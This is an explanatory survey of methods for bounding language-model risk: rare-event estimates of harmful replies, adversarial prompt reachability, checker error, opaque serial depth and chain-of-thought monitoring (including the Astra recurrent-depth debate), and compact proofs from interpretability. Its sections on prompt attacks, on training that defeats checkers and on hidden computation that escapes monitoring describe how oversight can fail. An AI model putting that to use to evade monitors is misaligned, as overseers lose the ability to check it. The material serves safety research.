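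A lower bound on the probability of a forbidden answer can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. It certified 20 prompts as risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER. However, the comparison used a threshold of 10 per cent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for violations with probabilities far below that.

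### Estimates for events too rare to sample

Ruling out a failure that happens once in a hundred million requests would take hundreds of millions of direct tests, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the failure rate with far fewer tests, though these estimates come without a guarantee.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the chance that a small transformer's top choice would be a particular token when its inputs were drawn from a known distribution. They chose tokens for which this chance was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces, worked best. Fitting a distribution to the model's final scores and extrapolating was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. Extrapolation needs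 no example of the rare output, so it resembles a simple version of estimates based on an explanation of the network.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's replies to the same request vary. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests had at least one harmful reply. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

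To avoid drawing so many replies, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each reply by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes a reply 1,000 times as likely, it counts for one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but the original model may produce some kind of harmful reply that the altered one almost never does. In that case most estimates will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples. Even innocent rewordings of a request changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

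Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address that problem by extrapolating across requests. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful reply and take the highest probability. This maximum rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they can extend the trend to a deployment with up to 1,000 times as many requests. Angell and colleagues make similar forecasts with their own estimates of each request's risk, which they consider better than the hand-made proxies that Jones and colleagues used. Both kinds of forecast assume that deployment resembles the test set. They also assume that the trend will continue, which no amount of test data can prove.

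*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. RareTrap reaches a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above a certain length, and one in ten of those prompts produces a much longer reply, the chance of the much longer reply is one in 100. At each stage the method makes small changes to the prompts that came closest to the rare event, so it can need as few as 200 trials. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found prompts that caused extremely long replies in all of them.

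Eshra and colleagues built an artificial distribution of prompts from another model's vocabulary. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models rather than estimates of what happens in deployment. The method also relies on a score that rises gradually, such as reply length. Dangerous advice may be harder to handle this way, since a refusal often doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

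### Outputs that some prompt can reach

All of these bounds concern a fixed prompt or a distribution of prompts, but an attacker can choose the prompt. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has a concept for this situation. The reachable set of a system is the set of all outputs that some permitted input can produce. If an attacker can add up to k tokens to a fixed text x, the reachable set is

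R = {y : for some u of at most k tokens, y is the model's most probable output given u and x}

The definition refers to the most probable output because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model sampled at temperature 1 can therefore produce any text in response to any prompt, even if only with a minute probability. A proof that no forbidden answer belongs to R would cover every attack of up to k tokens. In this terminology, a model is more controllable if users can get more outputs from it, including those its developer wants to prevent.

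In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) measured reachable sets for models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prefixes of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. They succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the passage's real next token, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens. Short prefixes could sometimes make even the least likely token the most likely.

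A failed search does not prove that an output is unreachable, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible additions of ten tokens, far too many to try. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer. If the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output exceeds a threshold, k added tokens cannot outweigh it. The threshold depends on how much the layer's weight matrices can stretch their inputs. But a language model has dozens of such layers with other steps between them, so this result does not yet rule out any reply from a complete model.

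*GenCtrl* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to dialogues and uses samples to estimate which values of an output property a user can bring about. The method works for black-box models, and its estimates have statistical guarantees, but these cover the sampled distribution, not every input an attacker might try. Cheng and colleagues found that control was fragile and depended heavily on the set-up.

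### When the checker is itself a trained model

A proof about toxicity that relies on Detoxify is a proof about Detoxify's scores. In an earlier set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, BEAVER certified 243 of 318 prompts as risky when the cut-off for toxicity was a score of 0.4, and 201 when it was 0.8. Both counts are correct for their own specification, but the proofs don't show which specification to use.

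A bound can still be useful if someone knows how often the checker errs. Suppose the checker flags a share a of all responses and misses a share m of the truly forbidden ones. The flagged responses then include a share 1 − m of the forbidden ones, so the true rate of forbidden responses is at most

a/(1 − m)

If BEAVER proves that the checker flags at most one in a million of the model's responses, and the checker misses a fifth of forbidden responses, the true rate of forbidden responses is at most 1.25 in a million. So a fairly poor checker weakens the bound only a little.

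The hard part is measuring m, the judge's miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to put an upper limit on the share of attacks that a judge model misses. For example, if a judge catches all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, the limit is about 1 per cent, by the same 3/n rule as for clean tests. But the formula requires the miss rate on forbidden responses from the model being tested, and if those are very rare, there may be few to measure it on.

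False alarms cause trouble when the event is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless replies to the same request will probably contain at least one false alarm. The 74 per cent that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B could in principle consist largely of such errors. Their result for Olmo-3-7B makes this less likely, since the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. However, it might err more often on Llama's. BEAVER's "risky" verdicts are less vulnerable to false alarms because they require violating replies to make up more than a tenth of the total probability.

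Training a model against the checker damages the bound more than either kind of error does. The training removes the forbidden responses that the checker catches and leaves the ones it misses, so m rises towards 1. The proven value of a may then fall while a/(1 − m) no longer gives a useful limit. Developers who want to rely on such a bound therefore need to keep the checker out of training and measure its misses again whenever the model changes.

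## Limiting how much a model can compute without visible reasoning

The architecture of ordinary language models gives some support to the premise that a model cannot do long pieces of work without writing them down in its chain of thought. A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce some text. Researchers have tried to make this limit precise, first with theorems about which problems such a network can solve, and more recently with a number they can calculate for a particular model.

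### Why long calculations go through text

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layer below, both at the current token and, through attention, at earlier ones. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but only the sampled token gets from the last layer back to the first. Suppose a calculation has 600 steps that must happen in order, and each of a model's 60 layers performs one step. The model then needs at least ten runs, and the first nine must pass on their results as text.

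Fewer tasks require a long sequence of steps than one might expect. If someone swaps five cups 1,000 times, following the swaps in order takes 1,000 steps. But one can also combine neighbouring swaps into 500 double moves, all at once, then combine those into 250, and so on until one remains, which takes only ten rounds. Transformers do a great deal of work in parallel, so the relevant measure is the smallest number of rounds a task allows, not the number of steps a person would take. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives practical examples of this kind of tracking, such as following the characters in a story, the moves in a chess game and the execution of a program.

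Experiments are consistent with this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a model with 6 billion parameters that, using intermediate steps, solved 20.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems, but 5.2 per cent after researchers trained it to answer directly. In the paper's own tests, written reasoning helped only on tasks that theorists believe are inherently sequential.

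### Theorems and the conjectures they need

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it at every input length n with the same constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with n. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

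Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in each of its internal values grows no faster than log n on inputs of length n. A constant-depth circuit can compute one layer, including the averaging in attention, because majority gates can add n numbers at constant depth. The number of layers is fixed, so stacking these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit.

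TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, but which problems lie outside it is mostly conjecture. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If TC⁰ ≠ P, transformers without a chain of thought cannot always work out whether a set of if–then rules leads to a contradiction. If TC⁰ ≠ NP, they cannot always solve SAT, the logical puzzle that makes verifying ReLU networks so hard. Most theorists expect both inequalities to be true, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ and P differ.

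How much a chain of thought raises the limit, if at all, depends on its length. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a chain that grows like log n leaves the model inside TC⁰, while chains of polynomial length let it solve exactly the problems in P (for an idealised form of attention). In the proof, the model simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. The machine's memory tape does not fit inside the network, so the model recovers what it needs from the text. It adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

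Some limits have been proved without relying on an unproven conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* credits Chen, Peng and Wu with the first such result, in 2024, for the kind of multi-layer transformer that language models use. Another limit concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a slightly narrower version of TC⁰, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that transformers fall within that version even with far more precise arithmetic than real models use. So no transformer can compute the permanents of arbitrarily large matrices without a chain of thought.

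All these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when inputs are short. A deployed model has a maximum input length, so the theorems alone do not rule out any task for it.

### What the AI-found proofs of 2026 changed

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but none of the main results removes the need for these conjectures. In October, OpenAI released a proof that random choices add nothing to what a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. The problems such a computer can solve form a class between TC⁰ and P, but the proof does not show that this class differs from either. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, adds that nothing in the release brings P versus NP closer to a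 solution.

Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for SAT. But no one has shown that SAT can be solved in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described P versus NP as open on 3 December. The new algorithm does not place SAT in TC⁰, because a TC⁰ circuit can have only polynomially many gates.

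The November proof that VP ≠ VNP does not carry over to ordinary circuits, even though it concerns the permanent. It shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix with only additions and multiplications takes more operations than any polynomial in n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits limited to these two operations may be much weaker than ordinary ones. The proof also provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and P.

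### Opaque serial depth

To get a figure for a particular model, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations instead of studying how they grow. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of the function f that the network computes is then

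Depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

where the size of C must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this restriction, a gigantic table listing the answer to every input would count as a shallow circuit. The researchers then mark some points in the computation as readable, such as the prompt and each token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

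Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step), for a total of four. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

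The network performs 47 operations in those nine steps. With eight units in each hidden layer, it would perform 159 operations but take only 11 steps, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes just one more step than adding four. Depth is therefore a poor measure of how much a network computes in total.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes f is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes f is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Longer texts make little difference. For the largest model the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The researchers also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds from a model's code, before anyone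 has trained the model. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those derived by hand. A loose upper bound is still correct, but it overstates how much hidden computation the model can do.

Other architectures can have much greater depth. The table follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis. L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the number of values that represent each token. The formulas leave out constant factors. The last column gives a rough count for a model with 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, and also ignores the logarithms.

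| Architecture | Growth of the bound | Layer-sized steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | 60 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 10,060 |
| Transformer with continuous hidden reasoning | L × T(log T + log D) | 600,000 |
| Model with unreadable long-term memory | no bound in L, T and D | unlimited |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next without moving up a layer, so a path through the computation can take 10,000 steps forward across tokens as well as 60 steps up through layers. In continuous hidden reasoning, the model feeds the activations of its last layer back into its first layer instead of writing a token. The whole network then runs 10,000 times without writing any text in between. A model that stores activations in a memory and retrieves them for later users can continue the same computation indefinitely.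 Counting every use of the memory could still give a bound on the depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that bound would be too high to offer any assurance.

### Which steps count as readable

The definition leaves open what counts as readable, and this choice can greatly change the bound. DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 if people cannot read these blends and 23,571 if they can. The matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times as high if the blends are unreadable and 1.1 times as high if they are readable.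 DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the higher figure by about two thirds.

Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent in each blend, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. On 800 user prompts, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. This is good evidence that the model does not need the rest of the blend for such tasks, but weaker evidence that the unmodified model never uses it. They also warn that their findings may not apply to models with different designs or more reinforcement learning.

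The same figures are a reason to be cautious about comparing architectures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than dense models, which use all of them. Their example had a bound of 4,096, but it also had only 28 layers and a text limit of 512 tokens. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, yet its bound is well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues give for the dense Gemma 4 31B. The mixture-of-experts model may actually be deeper, or the program's bound may be looser for its design.

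*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, September 2026), written mostly by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a stricter test of readability. A point in the computation counts as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Practically every possible output at that point must also have got its meaning from pretraining, which rules out newly invented symbols and blends of tokens. Finally, the developer must not have changed the model to treat these outputs as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own activations. DiffusionGemma fails the test because it uses blends of tokens, so it counts as a model of high depth even if Engels and colleagues can interpret most of what the blends contain.

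The test is strict about a model's architecture, but it still counts a chain of thought as readable if the text turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way because they want a measure that a developer can calculate before training starts. They recommend measuring separately how informative the text is. Even clear text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, or may leave out the part that matters, as in Wadhwa and colleagues' tests on secure code.

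Under the new definition, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Gemma 3 1B then has a depth of at most 1,954, from 22 layers of at most 73 each, four layers of at most 79 each, and 32 steps to choose the token. The earlier bound for the same model was 4,490, so depths can be compared only if they were calculated the same way.

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure clearly fails in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure with a depth of 100 twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to the model's total depth. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contribute to hidden reasoning. A developer could justify leaving it out, but such exceptions require judgement, and future cases may be less clear.

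### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question of depth became public just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. In this design, also called a looped transformer, a token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did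 not.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor chains of thought, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors Astra's, though Kahn writes that such a model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, but so do ordinary layers and larger models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* likewise argues that 32 layers run twice are not inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers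 run once.

The difference is that a developer can easily change the number of loops. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, noted that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now but could turn up with little or no further training. It is uncertain how much the extra loops would help. The research model Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, could use 64 afterwards, but later looped models have used fewer, and the largest one published by the time of the dispute used two.

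Pachocki's figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the company's best models before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by about 22 per cent a year, so it would normally take three to four years to double.

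OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that greater depth could be a significant part of it. Outsiders would need to know both models' depth to test this, and Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish such figures.

### From bounded depth to bounded capability

To prove that a model cannot do a task, one must bound the model's depth and also prove that the task needs more depth than that. For Gemma 3 1B, this would mean proving that no circuit of reasonable size can do the task in 4,490 steps. Complexity theory has hardly any proofs of this kind. Its conjectures mostly concern depths that stay constant or grow like log n, and log₂ n is only 15 for the longest text that Gemma 3 1B accepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that, under widely held conjectures,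 circuits of such low depth cannot solve the problem of planning in an uncertain world. But these conjectures do not establish how large a planning problem must be before a model with a depth of several thousand cannot solve it.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection during the Astra dispute. He had asked experts on circuit complexity about the argument, and they had so far agreed that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. He called a bound in the hundreds "fake". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models perform more than 100 operations in a row for each token.

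Small increases in depth may matter too. The same article cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that models could complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that held generally, doubling the layers would make these tasks about six times as long. Its author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Still, "within a factor of two" may leave room for a considerable change in what a model can do without visible reasoning.

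A bound on depth does not limit what a model can do in parallel. A single run can compare many options at once, and a model that has memorised a dangerous recipe can recite it without a long calculation. The bound is most useful for harmful tasks that require developing and revising a plan over many steps. Even then, it applies to the whole system only if nothing unreadable passes between runs or between models. Agents that exchanged activations instead of text could do far more hidden work than any one of them alone, often with little increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that a group of models can do without passing through readable text.

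## Using an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it

A bound on depth is the same for every network of a given design, whatever the network has learned. Verifiers that work from the weights take account of what the network has learned, but they treat the weights as unstructured numbers, and large networks have too many cases for them to check. Someone who knew how a network reaches its answers might be able to skip most of those cases. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find this out by reverse-engineering the weights, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program.

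In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of this kind into proofs that a network's average score on a given distribution of inputs is at least some number b. Each proof combines a program that calculates b from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true score for any network of the same design. The argument is short and only has to be written once, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero takes almost no computation but proves nothing useful, while one that runs the network on every possible input finds the exact score but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation of the network makes it possible to write programs between these extremes. If the explanation is wrong,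 b will be too low, but it still won't exceed the true score.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

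The networks all work in much the same way. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so after softmax each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Given 10, 12, 9 and 11, a typical network puts about 71 per cent of its attention on the 12 and 21 per cent on the 11. It then copies what it attends to, so 12 gets the highest output score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. When the researchers removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy moved from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

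The brute-force proof uses none of this. It runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

The next proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If filling the spare places in the sequence with copies of any one smaller number never makes the network answer wrongly, then no mixture of smaller numbers will either. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are fewer than 64³ (about 262,000), along with the number of copies of the third number. It assumes the worst possible order and calculates the tables it needs only once. This takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows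 with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

A program that uses less computation can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to rely on more of the explanation. A number five below the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention, so its exact value matters little. The program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume that the most harmful of them is present. It makes a similar worst-case assumption about the direct path. These simplifications reduce the computation to about 2 million operations but lower the guarantee to 70.2 per cent.

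The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column measures how much the explanation leaves unspecified, by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's general structure were right. For brute force, these are 64 output scores for every sequence.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
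| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Cheaper error limits for attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The averaging trick reduces a loss of precision that also occurs in interval bounds, where two units that share an input are treated as independent. Suppose a program must find the smallest possible value of f + g, where both depend on y. When y is 0, f is 0 and g is about 10, and when y is 1, f is about 10 and g is 0. The sum is always about 10, but a program that minimises f and g separately gets 0, because it uses a different y for each. If g depends mostly on y and only slightly on anything else, the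 program can add the average of g for each y to f before minimising, then minimise the small remainder separately, which gives a result close to 10.

### Grading an explanation by its bound

The proofs can also test the explanation. Interpretability researchers often check an explanation by replacing the parts of the network it leaves out with zeros or average values and seeing whether the network still works. A compact proof in effect replaces those parts with the worst values they could take, so if the explanation leaves out something important, the bound is low.

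For example, in one version of the explanation, a number's attention score depends only on its own size and not on the last number in the sequence. If this were exactly true, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores would consist of a single pattern. In the trained networks, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, though the ratio varies between networks. Gross and colleagues found that proofs assuming a single pattern tended to give better guarantees when the ratio was higher, even though the proofs were equally long. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

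A test like this is useful because plausible explanations can conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case involving networks trained on group operations, tasks such as working out the result of two successive reshuffles of a set of cards. Two teams studied the same model and each produced an explanation that appeared valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. If someone turned both explanations into proofs of similar length, the explanation whose proof gave the higher guarantee would be better supported.

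A low guarantee is harder to interpret, since it may come from a clumsy proof. The averaging trick, for example, raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent without reducing the number of things left unexplained.

### Small errors without a pattern

The main obstacle to scaling up compact proofs is the part of the network that no explanation covers. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. If the program first multiplies them and then reduces the result to its main pattern, the leftover error is small. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the leftover errors combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues found that this made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

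For example, suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. The total could be as high as 100, but if the signs are random, its size will usually be around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors cancel, which may require the full calculation that the proof was meant to avoid. If every layer made the limit 100 times too pessimistic, it would be a million times too pessimistic after three layers. Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-understandable explanation of why the errors stay small.

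Their networks were also unusually simple, with a single layer, no ReLU units and no normalisation step. Even so, the researchers could not find a much shorter proof for the part that copies the attended numbers. The method works for any score that someone can define precisely, but few tasks are as easy to specify as finding the largest of four numbers.

### Estimates that give up certainty

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been working on this and describes its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its heuristic explanations, which it now usually calls mechanistic estimates, use a network's structure to calculate a quantity such as the network's accuracy. They treat unexplained errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For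 the 10,000 errors above, such an estimate would put the total near 1, but it might be wrong, and the method sets no limit on how far off it could be.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges an estimate by comparing it with random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced a conjecture called the matching sampling principle in 2025. Roughly, it holds that for any amount of computing, some mechanistic method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, if the method is given suitable advice about the network's structure, which serves as the explanation.

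Using a network's structure can give a more accurate estimate of its average output than sampling. For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for whole networks with random weights. The method calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that compete with sampling on some other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible solutions that satisfy a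 random logical formula. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered prizes totalling at least $100,000 for better estimates on random networks, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers of 256 units.

Random networks are untrained, so these estimates don't require an explanation of what training produced. Making such estimates for trained networks is much harder. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, collects trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The most closely studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

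The smallest of these has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, and is wrong on about one in 13,000 sequences. The researchers calculated this error rate with a handful of operations by working out where the network's output changes sign, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, they used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling.

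ARC's researchers have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others compare running maxima of this kind with the latest number. The researchers used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and the descriptions of the first five are only approximate, and nobody has accounted for their errors. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

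ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation is complete. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given those facts. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048, for 22. The total of 40 bits is about as much as training plausibly had to get right, so the explanation counts as complete. A complete explanation, like a compact proof, has to be short and leave little unexplained. Other researchers have tried to fully understand networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) or group operations, but ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding most of the networks in AlgZoo.

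ARC had conjectured a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, in which some mechanistic method would always do slightly better than random sampling. A random sample's average squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The mechanistic method's squared errors would instead add up to a finite total. In December, a counterexample to a closely related conjecture made this one very likely false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which they checked in Lean.

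The conjecture's failure does not refute the matching sampling principle, but it makes the search for mechanistic methods harder to automate. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so nobody can tell an AI system to search for mechanistic methods and check the results automatically. A finite total error would have given the search a formal target. Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now consider that a mistake, partly because they think they should have expected AI systems to be able to solve such a problem soon.

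In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the ultimate purpose of these methods. Developers would watch for new structure as a model trains, turn it into advice for an estimator and use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would not need an example of the failure, which is a great advantage over testing. They would then train the model to reduce the estimated probability. This step carries the same danger as training against a checker. The danger is smaller with a compact proof, because the model's true score cannot be below a sound lower bound, even after training to raise that bound.

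### Do readable neurons bring proofs closer?

While ARC struggled with networks of a few hundred parameters, other researchers reported in late 2026 that the neurons in large language models are easier to understand than most of the field had thought. Neurons are the individual units in the layers that alternate with attention. Earlier work had found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in more readable terms.

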